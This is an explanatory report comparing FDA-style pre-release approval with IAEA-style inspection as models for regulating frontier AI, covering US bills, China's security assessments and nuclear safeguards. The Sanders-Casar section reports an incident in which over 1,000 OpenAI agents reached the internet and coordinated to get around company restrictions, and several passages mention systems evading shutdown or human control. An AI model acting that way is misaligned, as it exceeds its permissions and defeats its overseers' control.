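# Approval or inspection: two models for binding rules on AI development

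## Two ways to make a safety rule binding

A frontier model is a general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) model that is among the most capable of its time. A small number of companies build these models, and since 2023 legislators, researchers and several of the companies have proposed binding safety rules for developers. Most of these proposals are modeled on one of two existing institutions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a new drug off the market until its maker has tested it and the agency has approved it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check what states declare about their nuclear material.

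Each institution is an example of a more general model. In an approval regime, a regulator requires tests and can refuse the next step, such as release, based on the results. In an inspection regime, parties declare their activities, and an outside body checks the declarations and looks for undeclared activity, meaning regulated activity that a party hides.

### What makes a standard binding

A binding standard is a safety rule that a law or treaty requires those it covers to meet, with consequences for failure. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), Andrew Tutt, then a lawyer at the US Department of Justice, wrote a sample standard for self-driving cars. It would require the driving algorithm to have, with 95% statistical confidence, fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a limit Tutt took from American road figures for 2012. Such a standard becomes binding only when a legal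 authority says who must meet it, somebody checks that they do, and a company that falls short faces consequences. Three weaker arrangements each lack at least one of these elements.

Under a voluntary commitment, a carmaker announces that it will stay below 1.13. It may keep that promise, but it can also drop it and risk only its reputation. In *An FDA for AI?*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed Connor Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who discussed the safety commitments that AI companies had made to the White House. Dunlop said that no company had yet refused outright to assess a large model's risks before releasing it, and that it was an open question what a regulator would do if one did. Voluntary schemes are still in use. Roll Call reported that President Trump signed an executive order in 2026 setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

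A reporting duty binds the carmaker to publish its accident rate but sets no limit on that rate, so a company that truthfully reports three fatal accidents per 100 million miles has complied. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) gives a real example, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which required developers of certain powerful models to report test results to the government but did not make release depend on them. President Trump revoked the order in 2025. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, was close to this type. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* called it "a visibility bill at heart" because it consisted mostly of transparency reports, incident reports and outside audits, although it also contained an emergency power.

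Under liability after harm, the law leaves the carmaker alone until somebody is hurt and sues, as it does with most products. Senator Lindsey Graham noted at a May 2023 hearing (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*) that if a ladder fails, the buyer can sue the people who made it. Tutt doubts that lawsuits will work as well for algorithms that learn from data. Courts have a workable idea of what makes a person negligent, but not an algorithm. A bad decision may come from a programming error, the training data or bad luck, and an outsider often cannot tell which. Several companies may also share the blame, if one wrote the code, another sold the data and a third employed the person meant to confirm each decision. Tutt concludes that courts will respond too slowly, especially where errors are rare and serious. The argument seems strongest for harms so large that no company could pay for them.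 For ordinary harms, it shows that lawsuits will be slow and expensive, as lawsuits usually are.

These instruments can be used together. Carpenter and Ezell point out that approval of medicines has long existed alongside liability and other kinds of regulation. A US Senate draft from September 2026 also combined a duty of care for AI firms with a government power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

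### Approval and inspection compared

Under approval, an official must decide whether a product is safe enough to proceed. Carpenter and Ezell insist that approval is more than control over market entry. Governments have many ways to control entry and to make firms run tests, but an approval regime ties the two together. The regulator requires the tests and uses the results to decide whether to permit or refuse the product. The power to refuse also gives the regulator influence over the testing, because a firm that needs permission has reason to run its trials the way the regulator wants. The regulator can also approve a product for limited uses. Tutt imagines a regulator that approves a self-driving algorithm as cruise control, for highway use only, and penalises anyone who sells it for something else.

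An inspector, by contrast, checks whether a party did what it declared. The inspector does not have to judge whether the activity is wise or safe, because the treaty has already settled what each party may do. Inspectors confirm that declared sites are what the party says they are, and they search for sites the party left off the list. Negotiators sometimes grant inspectors only one of these powers. A proposed nuclear deal between the United States and Saudi Arabia would let inspectors in with as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* (2026). Inspectors working under that deal alone could confirm every entry on the Saudi list without knowing whether the list was complete.

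| | Approval regime | Inspection regime |
|---|---|---|
| Question for the official | Is this product safe enough to proceed? | Did this party do what it declared? |
| Best-known example | FDA | IAEA |
| Whom the rule addresses | A firm | A state, which must in turn control the firms on its territory |
| What the rule covers | A product, and the next step the firm wants to take with it | Activities, sites and materials; for AI, most likely data centres and computing power |
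| When the check comes | Before the next step | While the activity goes on, at intervals or at short notice |
| Who bears the burden of proof | The firm must show that the product is safe enough | The state must declare fully and give access; the inspecting body must find any discrepancy |
| What follows a failure | The regulator refuses or withdraws permission, and can penalise a firm that goes ahead without it | The inspecting body reports to its member states, which decide on pressure or sanctions |

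When evidence is thin, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. A regulator that has seen too little evidence can refuse approval, and the product has to wait. In the interview with Hendrix, Dunlop contrasted this with the UK's AI Safety Institute in 2023. Companies had agreed to give the institute early access to their models, but it was up to the institute to find something wrong with them. Dunlop wanted developers to have to show that their systems were safe.

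When inspectors have seen too little to verify compliance, they can only report that. *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's nuclear sites* (Yamaguchi and Gambrell, 2026) describes such a case. Iran had kept the IAEA out of its uranium enrichment sites since the war with Israel in 2025, so the agency could not verify what had become of the country's stockpile. The agency could not force Iran to let inspectors in, and when its head announced in June 2026 that inspections would go ahead, the announcement was based on an interim deal between Iran and the United States.

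In practice, the two models in the table overlap. The FDA also inspects factories, and a nuclear power plant usually answers to both the national regulator that licenses it and the IAEA. "Approval" and "inspection" describe the main question an official has to settle, and one institution can have both kinds of official.

### The life of a frontier model

A drug reaches the public at a fairly clear moment, but a frontier model's risks change at several points, and a check could happen at any of them.

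Developers train a model by feeding a very large amount of text and other data through it on thousands of specialised chips, usually for weeks or months. Training gradually adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has the weights can copy and run the model. The computing power used in training is called compute, and engineers count it in arithmetic operations. Because compute is measurable, lawmakers like to use it to decide which models a law covers. They do this by setting a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, a one followed by 26 zeros, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

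Once training ends, the company's staff test the model and may also use it internally before its release, a period that can last months. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the U.S. Senate hearing that the company had spent more than six months evaluating its GPT-4 model between the end of training and release. Carpenter and Ezell see a weakness in the drug comparison here, because there is little risk that someone will seize an unreleased drug and put it to other uses, while a thief can copy an unreleased model. They therefore ask whether approval should come earlier, before a large training run or even before a company may operate the data centre where it trains and stores such models.

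The company can release the model in two ways. It can keep the weights on its own computers and let customers use the model over the internet, in which case it can change or withdraw the model later. Or it can publish the weights, after which anyone can download them and no regulator can recall the copies.

Developers and customers can keep modifying a model after its release. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, or build software around it that lets it browse the web and run programs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, gave the Senate an example from that spring. OpenAI had released plugins that connected its chatbot, ChatGPT, to other services, and within weeks somebody outside the company had built Auto-GPT, a program that gave such a model access to the internet and to source code. A regulator who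 had approved the original chatbot would not have examined anything like Auto-GPT. Carpenter and Ezell treat this as a problem of definition, since an approval regime has to define when a changed model counts as a new one. The July text of the FRONTIER Act partly addressed this by adding the compute of any later "substantial modification" to that of the original training run. That rule would cover heavy retraining but not Auto-GPT, which involved little or no training.

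A rule could require approval before training, internal use or release. The comparison with drug approval suggests requiring it before release, and some current US bills would also require a test before internal use. Inspection fits training best, because frontier training takes large data centres and a great deal of electricity and money, all of which are hard to hide. A finished set of weights fits on a few storage drives, so an inspector has far less to look for.

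### Where the two proposals came from

Tutt proposed an FDA for software before the current generation of AI, in a March 2016 blog post, also called *An FDA for Algorithms*, and at length in the law review article the following year. The examples were self-driving cars, stock-trading programs and software that screens job applicants. Tutt wanted a federal agency with powers ranging from setting technical standards and ordering disclosure to approving algorithms before sale. The agency would have left most algorithms alone. It would have been strictest with complex and dangerous ones, requiring their makers to show that the algorithms were safe and effective for their intended use and that satisfactory measures would prevent harmful misuse. Tutt also argued that Congress had strengthened the FDA only after drugs had killed or maimed people, and that it could act on algorithms before a disaster.

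The proposal reached a wide audience on 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when a U.S. Senate subcommittee heard Altman, Marcus and Christina Montgomery of IBM. Senator John Kennedy asked each of them for specific rules. Marcus first asked for "a safety review like we use with the FDA prior to widespread deployment", then for an agency that would monitor products after release and could recall them. Altman proposed an agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also proposed tests that a model must pass before deployment and audits by independent experts. Graham, who also favoured licensing, compared AI to nuclear power, where building a plant requires a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Montgomery disagreed, as IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest for the riskiest,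 and saw no need for a new agency.

The inspection model came up more briefly at the same hearing. Senator Richard Durbin asked what an American agency could do about AI from abroad. Altman cited the IAEA as a precedent and said that American influence over the chip supply chain might make international standards workable, "even though it sounds on its face like an impractical idea".

Six days later Altman and two co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, put the idea in writing in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). By superintelligence they meant future systems far more capable than a machine with general human-level ability. They wrote that efforts to build it would probably need "something like an IAEA", an international authority over every project above some threshold of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety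 standards and restrict deployment and security levels. Tracking compute and energy use would help make this practical. Companies could begin meeting such requirements voluntarily, and individual countries could follow. They wanted models below the threshold to stay free of licences and audits.

Despite the name, OpenAI's proposed authority would do much more than the IAEA, which verifies declarations about nuclear material but does not decide whether a reactor may start up. An authority that tests AI systems and restricts their deployment would be both an inspectorate and an approval regulator, on a world scale. Quartz's *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model* objected at the time that even the IAEA had a mixed record in controlling the spread of nuclear technology. That is a fair warning about inspection, but it does not address the proposed approval power, which the IAEA lacks.

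As of December 2026, no international inspection body for AI exists. Altman briefed the UN Security Council on AI in September, and the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) argued that month that arms control for AI would fail without a way to check on commitments. In October, Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) reported that Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thought an AI counterpart of the IAEA unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control. Approval has come further in the United States, but only in proposed bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September and none had reached the floor of the House. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before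 Congress on 4 December. None is law, but all three would let the government block dangerous models, and one of them, the MONITOR Act, would require a licence for every release of an advanced model.

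## The case for government approval before release

People who want governments to approve frontier models usually have the FDA's procedure for new drugs in mind. It takes years, and the agency can stop a drug at several points along the way.

### How a drug reaches the market

A company first tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals. Before giving the drug to people, it must file an investigational new drug application containing the animal results, a description of how it makes the drug and a plan for the first trial. The trial can start 30 days later unless the FDA orders the company to wait. This first review protects the volunteers and comes years before anyone can buy the drug.

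Trials on people usually have three phases. In Phase 1 the company gives the drug to a few dozen people, most of them healthy, to look for toxic effects and find a tolerable dose. In Phase 2 it treats up to a few hundred patients with the disease to see whether the drug seems to work. In Phase 3 it tests the drug on hundreds or thousands of patients, normally against a placebo or an existing treatment. The larger number of patients makes rare side effects easier to detect. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000, the chance of at least one case appearing is about 5% in a trial with 50 people and about 95% in a trial with 3,000. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the FDA follows the trials on roughly the same schedule as the company, though in less detail. This makes it harder for a company to run several trials and report only the best one.

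The company then submits a new drug application, a very large dossier with the trial data, manufacturing records and a proposed label. FDA doctors, chemists and statisticians review it, and most decisions take between six months and a year. The agency can approve the drug or write to the company explaining what is missing, and the company may have to run another trial. The label of an approved drug states which patients it is for, the dose and the warnings. Approval is for particular uses, and the company may promote the drug only for those, although doctors can prescribe it for others.

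After approval, the FDA often requires further studies, known as Phase 4 trials. It also collects reports of side effects and inspects factories, and it can order label changes or withdraw approval.

The FDA requires approval before release for only some of the products it oversees. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the agency regulates food largely through inspection and that new foods generally don't need its permission. Among medical devices, only Class III, the most innovative and risky, goes through the full approval process. AI proposals that cover only the most capable models take a similar approach.

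### How Congress built the veto

Congress created these powers over sixty years, mostly after people had died. In 1901 thirteen children in St Louis died after doctors gave them a diphtheria treatment made from the blood of a horse that had tetanus. The Biologics Control Act of 1902 required makers of vaccines and similar products to hold a licence and accept inspections, but not to run trials on patients.

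Congress passed the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 after journalists had spent years exposing dirty meatpacking plants and medicines that contained undisclosed opiates. The Act banned adulterated and mislabelled products, but a company could still sell a new drug without a licence. The government had to discover a problem and prove its case in court, by which time people had already taken the drug.

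The limits of that law became obvious in 1937. The S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The company had checked the product's flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Selling an untested drug was legal, and the FDA could seize the stock only because the company had called it an "elixir", a word that implied it contained alcohol. In 1938 Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to give the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The FDA's power to block a drug was still weak, because a company could start selling it if the agency did not object within a set period, initially 60 days.

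Thalidomide tested that arrangement. A West German company had sold the drug as a sedative since 1957, and it caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide. When the American firm Richardson-Merrell applied to sell it in 1960, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the safety evidence inadequate and repeatedly asked for more, which restarted the review period each time. The application was still pending when news of the birth defects arrived in late 1961. The company had meanwhile given the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors for what it called research, and some American children were born with the same injuries.

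The 1962 amendments to the act closed both gaps. A new drug now needed the FDA's approval, and could no longer go on sale just because the agency had not objected. Companies had to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, using "adequate and well-controlled investigations". The amendments also gave the FDA much more control over testing on people and required patients' consent.

Thalidomide is probably the best single piece of evidence for a veto. The United States had far fewer victims than West Germany, and the main difference was that a US official, Frances Kelsey, could refuse to approve the drug. But the rule covered only sale, so her refusal did not stop Richardson-Merrell from distributing the drug to doctors, which counted as testing. An AI law that required approval only for general release would similarly allow developers to preview unapproved models to selected customers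 and use them internally.

### Why the veto makes testing better

Carpenter and Ezell's main theoretical point is that tests and a veto make each other more useful. A company usually knows more about its product than the regulator does. It also tends to settle for less evidence, because it collects the profits from a release while other people bear much of the harm.

A hypothetical example shows how a veto changes a company's decision. Suppose a company would earn $100 million from a safe product and lose $50 million on a harmful one, because lawsuits would recover only part of the damage. The public would gain $100 million from the safe product and lose $1 billion from the harmful one. On average, the company profits from a release if the chance of harm is below two-thirds, but the public benefits only if it is below about 9%. If the evidence so far suggests a 30% chance of harm, the company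 will release the product unless somebody stops it.

A regulator with a veto would refuse approval, and the firm would have to produce better evidence or give up. Suppose the firm runs a trial that every safe product passes and that catches four out of five harmful ones. A product that passes now has about an 8% chance of being harmful, which is low enough to approve. If the trial catches only half of the harmful products, that chance is about 18%, and the regulator should still refuse. The value of the veto therefore depends heavily on how good the test is, and good tests for AI are hard to develop.

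Carpenter and Ezell draw here on a mathematical model that Carpenter published with Michael Ting in 2007. In the model, the firm starts out better informed than the regulator, but both see every experiment. A firm that privately doubts its product therefore has a reason to drop it early rather than pay for trials it expects to fail. Carpenter and Ezell also observe that most of the cost of approval comes from these experiments, and relatively little from the agency's decision. The expense is real, but some of it pays for knowledge that the firm would otherwise have had no reason to produce.

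Companies that need future approvals also have a reason to keep a good reputation with the agency, which can make approval quicker and more likely. Drug companies make more profit from new products than from old ones, partly because patents expire, so even a rich company depends on a steady supply of approvals. The same incentive could be strong in AI, where developers often replace their leading models and compete to have the newest. It would do less to restrain a company that wanted to publish the weights of one model and had no plans for another.

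The regulator does not have to invent the tests. According to Carpenter and Ezell, the FDA's standards developed alongside the wider science of drug testing, and the idea of phased trials owed a lot to cancer research, especially at the National Cancer Institute. The FDA's contribution was to make companies use these methods.

### What approval regulation depends on

Drug approval works under conditions that other industries may not share. Carpenter and Ezell describe six of these conditions and compare them with the situation in frontier AI.

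| Condition | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable product | The law defines the molecule as the thing that needs approval | Developers and customers can change a model after release |
| Identifiable firms | High costs, patents and regulation make it clear who is developing what | The main developers are well known, but cheaper training could add many more |
| Measurable risks | Researchers know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and have statistics on them | Some possible harms have no precedent, so nobody can give them a reliable probability |
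| Observable testing | Firms register experimental drugs with the FDA, and hospitals and outside statisticians take part in trials | Developers share little about their internal tests and may not document them fully |
| Observable development | Insurers and licensed providers make unapproved drugs hard to sell | Large training runs need data centres, whose operators may notice them |
| A manageable industry with supporting institutions | The number of firms is limited, and doctors and other professionals help to enforce the rules | Few firms can afford frontier training, but there is no equivalent of the prescribing doctor |

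Carpenter and Ezell do not treat the conditions on this list as prerequisites for regulating AI. In medicine, regulation itself created some of them. The law defined what counts as a new drug, and companies set up departments to deal with the FDA, which made the companies easier to observe. The same could happen in AI, and Carpenter and Ezell say explicitly that they are not claiming approval is impossible for AI.

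It would take a lot of staff, though. Carpenter and Ezell draw a comparison with American banking, where government agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners as of May 2022 and follow hundreds or even thousands of indicators on each institution every quarter. No government watches AI developers that closely. A legislature could fix this by paying for examiners and requiring records, but it could not make risk measurable just by passing a law. It can require a company to run tests but cannot guarantee that anyone knows which tests to run.

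### Weaker control once a drug is on sale

The FDA's power drops sharply after approval. A company can't sell a drug until it finishes the trials needed for approval, but afterwards it can earn money from the drug whether or not it finishes further studies. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the new drugs the FDA approved in 2008, for which the agency had recorded 85 commitments to do further studies. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of them (31%) and submitted another 8 for review, leaving 51 outstanding.

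Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, shows how long a withdrawal can take. The FDA approved it in 2011 on early evidence and required the company to run a further trial to confirm the benefit. That trial found no benefit in 2019. The agency proposed withdrawing the drug in 2020, the company contested the proposal, and the FDA made its final decision to withdraw it in April 2023. Women could still get the drug for about four years after the trial found no benefit.

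Approval can also miss a serious risk. Merck's painkiller Vioxx passed review in 1999, and millions of people had taken it by the time the company withdrew it in 2004, after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the technology industry, also describes several institutional problems at the FDA in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). The cost of approval protects large companies from competition, and staff move back and forth between the agency and the firms it regulates. Fees from drug companies give the FDA enough money to carry out reviews, but the agency must regularly account for its budget to those companies, which the institute considers a significant weakness.

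For AI, the regulator's loss of influence after approval looks like the most serious of these problems. A pill has the same chemistry five years after approval, but customers find new uses for a model and build new software around it. If an AI regulator had the FDA's powers and lost as much influence after release, it would be weakest when it was learning the most. This is a reason to set firm deadlines for any later studies, with approval lapsing automatically if the developer misses them, and to do some of the checks earlier.

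### The argument for an AI version

The Ada Lovelace Institute made the most direct case in *Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop. Stein and Dunlop compared foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products, with Class III medical devices such as heart implants. They argued that the models are at least as complex as these devices and more novel, and that their risks could be as severe. It therefore made little sense to them to demand strong evidence of safety for a heart implant and none for a foundation model. They wanted regulators to scrutinize a model throughout its life, developers to carry the burden of proof, and the industry to fund the regulator through fees.

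Carpenter and Ezell discuss a further suggestion from Stein and Dunlop, that regulators may also want to approve the companies that deploy a model, because those companies can add or remove safeguards. But a deployer often has less expertise than the original developer and less information about the model. A hospital that buys access to a model, for example, could reasonably show how its staff will use it but would struggle to show what the model learned in training.

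The AI Now Institute's study contains some of the best arguments for approval, though the institute takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency. Fines do little to deter very large technology companies, which can budget for them. Access to the market is worth far more to these companies, so the institute sees a regulator's power and a company's incentive to comply as greatest before release.

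Approval also produces information. The study's introduction cites Amy Kapczynski, a legal scholar and adviser to the project, who has argued that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. On this view, nobody should put off regulating AI models just because they are poorly understood, since companies will do more of the necessary research once their sales depend on it. The history of medicine supports this up to a point. Drug trials improved greatly after 1962, but biologists already had a rough idea of how a poison damages a liver, and the equivalent knowledge about AI models is much less developed.

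The AI Now Institute would like AI companies to show benefits as well as safety. The FDA weighs the two together, so it will accept harsh side effects from a cancer drug that it would not accept from a headache pill. AI policy has concentrated on harms, and the institute thinks developers' claims about benefits have gone largely unexamined. Showing benefit would be hard for a frontier model, because a drug company names one disease, while a general-purpose model has thousands of uses that no single trial could cover. The institute acknowledges this and thinks FDA-style review fits best at the level of the application, such as a tool for screening job applicants. For the underlying model, it suggests looking at how financial regulators handle risks to the whole financial system.

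That is a significant concession, because reviewing applications one at a time would miss the worst harms that supporters of approval have in mind. Help with a biological weapon, for example, could come from the general model without any specialised application.

*Certified Safe* (2024), by Cole Salvador, proposes reviewing the general model itself. The scheme covers only the largest AI projects and requires approval at two main points, before a large training run and before deployment. The regulator keeps monitoring after that. The first approval resembles the FDA's permission to start human trials. The model does not exist yet, so the regulator has to judge the developer's plans, security and past conduct. The second approval can use test results. Salvador's five main difficulties are preventing deployment without permission, dealing with unreliable tests, deciding exactly what a model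 must show to pass, keeping safe models out of the process and limiting the burden of regulation.

Requiring approval both before training and before release fits the risks of AI better than requiring it only before release, because a thief can steal a model, or its developer can misuse it, before its release. The drawback is that an official who turns down a training run has to rely on a forecast of what the model will be able to do. A reasonable compromise might be to base the first approval mostly on security and the second mostly on the model's behaviour.

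### The American proposals

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the simplest of the current US designs. Schiff introduced it on 3 December 2026, according to the press release carried by Targeted News Service. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations for advanced models, and developers would need approval before releasing one. Hashim and colleagues report that independent verification organisations would do the testing, so the government would rely on their evidence when making its decisions. They also say the bill would, in effect, write the Trump administration's existing practice into law. The Center for American Progress had argued in August, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that the administration's framework for frontier models was voluntary in name only.

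Senator Schiff argued in a September 2026 essay, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, that Congress had failed on social media by leaving the companies to regulate themselves. Schiff also praised the idea of placing "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and wanted a law requiring all of them to accept them.

Independent testers would let a small agency draw on more expertise than it could hire. The FDA similarly examines drug trials that it does not run. But the FDA has its own statisticians to go through the data, and a regulator that read only the testers' conclusions would be much easier to mislead. The testers also need to be able to fail a model without losing business, a concern similar to the AI Now Institute's worry about industry fees.

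Testing and permission were already separate in model legislation that the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published in 2024. Independent auditors would certify a frontier model's safeguards, and a proposed Frontier AI Administration would then review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal relied on government testing instead. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described a Department of Energy programme that would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models before release. The bill set fines of at least $1 million a day. A large developer might decide it could afford even that, so the power to keep a model off the market matters more than the size of the fine.

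Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further, permanently banning superintelligence and requiring permits for work on some other systems. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as any system that meets either of two tests. The first is matching or exceeding human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or being easily modifiable to do so. The second is being able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. The bill would also pause all advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as getting around shutdown commands.

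Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that companies would need credentials from the new department to work on "advanced" AI. The department's secretary would define that term and could adjust the threshold as the technology changed. Companies would also have to give the secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. Penalties for individuals could include up to 20 years in prison or a 10-year ban from the industry, and Sanders and Casar propose a "corporate death penalty" for companies. They compare the prison terms to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

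The sponsors want control over development as well as release. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, gives their reasons. It describes an incident that came to light in July 2026, in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. A rule covering only public release would not apply to agents that a company runs for its own purposes. The announcement also cites earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their models outgrew their safeguards, and accuses all three of doing nothing meaningful to back them up.

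The bill's weak point is its first definition of superintelligence. Models already on sale match people at many kinds of tasks, and it is unclear how many kinds make a "broad range". A strict reading could ban existing products permanently, with no route to approval, while a loose reading leaves the agency to decide what Congress has prohibited. The second definition is closer to what the sponsors fear, but testing for it would be very difficult because no one can safely let a system try to overthrow a government.

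The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which the advocacy group published on 4 December 2026, also combines approval with prohibition. It would require independent safety testing before developers use or deploy the systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones. Hamza Chaudhry, its author, cites the risks of cyberattacks, help with chemical and biological weapons, and systems that evade human control, and notes that no federal law requires an evaluation of these risks before release. Because the proposal applies to use as well as deployment, it would cover a model that a company uses only internally. In earlier recommendations to the Senate, the Future of Life Institute had asked for a licensing system in which developers must prove that an advanced model is suitable for release and independent auditors can prohibit it.

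A ban and an approval process need different kinds of evidence. A regulator approving a model has to decide whether its risks are acceptable, possibly with conditions attached, while an official enforcing a ban only has to decide whether the model belongs to a prohibited class, however useful it might be. Combining the two makes sense if some systems are so dangerous that no test result could justify releasing them.

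### China's security assessments

China has required a form of review before release since 15 August 2023, when its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect. The rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Although the official term is "filing", the regulator examines the submission and can hold it back, so in practice the provider needs its acceptance before launching.

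The provider carries out the assessment itself or hires somebody to do it, then sends the results to the regulator's local office. That office can test the model before passing the case to the national office. A 2024 technical standard, TC260-003, listed 31 risks to test for, in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of individuals' rights, and answers too inaccurate for sensitive uses such as medical advice.

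The standard required providers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, draw at least 1,000 of them for the assessment and show that at least 90% of the model's answers were acceptable. In a separate test, the model had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample of legitimate ones. The 5% limit prevented a provider from passing with a model that refused everything. A national standard with much the same structure replaced this one in November 2025.

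By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted filings for 302 services, 238 of them that year, and the total reached 346 by the end of March 2025. These figures are good evidence that a government can review generative models before release without halting the industry. They are much weaker evidence that review prevents catastrophes. A 90% pass mark allows 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, which may be tolerable for offensive or inaccurate text but would be far too many for usable instructions for making a weapon. The 2024 standard told providers to pay attention to deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons, but set no pass mark for any of them.

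The Chinese rules also do not apply to a company that develops a model or uses it internally without offering it to the public in China. A developer can therefore train a very capable model and run it inside the company for months before it has to file anything.

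## The case for international inspection

A national approval regime covers only the companies a government can reach. For medicines this is usually enough, because a country can keep an unapproved drug out of its own pharmacies whatever its neighbours allow. It is much harder to keep out the effects of a dangerous AI model built abroad. If the model can break into computers or help a person make a pathogen, it threatens people whose own regulator never approved it. Supporters of international inspection therefore want a way to check what happens in other countries' laboratories and data centres. They most often cite the IAEA's system for nuclear material as a precedent.

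### How IAEA safeguards work

Safeguards are the IAEA's measures to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Verification is the broader term for the methods one party uses to gain confidence that another is keeping a rule. For safeguards, the rule comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material.

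The state first declares to the agency how much uranium and plutonium it has and where, and hands over the design of each facility. The state must also keep a national system of accounts. Whenever material arrives at a plant, leaves it or changes form, the operator records the change and the state reports it to the agency.

Inspectors then treat each plant rather like a bank account. About once a year the operator measures everything on the site, and the agency works out how much material is unaccounted for:

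material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant started the year with 500 kg of plutonium, received 8,000 kg, shipped 7,900 kg and ended with 590 kg, 10 kg is unaccounted for. Somebody may have stolen it, it may be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly wrong.

Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor material between measurements. After measuring a container's contents, an inspector closes it with a seal that nobody can open without leaving traces, so the next inspector only has to check the seal. Cameras in tamper-resistant housings photograph places from which someone could remove material, such as the pool where a reactor's used fuel cools.

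During inspections, agency staff compare the plant's books with the state's reports, count items, check seals and measure radiation. They send samples to the agency's laboratories near Vienna. They also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, because a few microscopic particles can reveal that a plant has enriched uranium further than its operator declared. Most inspections follow a schedule, though some come at short notice.

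Every year the agency draws a conclusion about each state. For most states with full safeguards, it concludes only that their declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. For roughly 70 states that have accepted wider access, it concludes that all their nuclear material stayed in peaceful use, which means that inspectors also found no sign of undeclared activity.

When inspectors find a discrepancy that the state cannot explain, the agency's director general reports it to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The Board can vote that the state has broken its obligations and refer the case to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto either step. The agency's own sanctions are limited to withdrawing technical help and suspending a state's membership rights.

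The agency bases its inspectors' targets on the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. It also sets a goal for how soon inspectors should detect that such an amount has gone missing.

| Material | Significant quantity | Basic detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | Within one month |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Within one month |
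| Plutonium still inside used reactor fuel | 8 kg | Within three months |
| Low-enriched uranium, such as ordinary reactor fuel | 75 kg of uranium-235 | Within one year |

The deadlines roughly follow breakout time, which is the time a party needs to reach a forbidden capability once it stops complying. A state with low-enriched uranium would still have to enrich it further, so inspectors can check less often. But the agency estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days, so even an inspector who met the one-month goal might be too late.

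### Why accounting needs cameras

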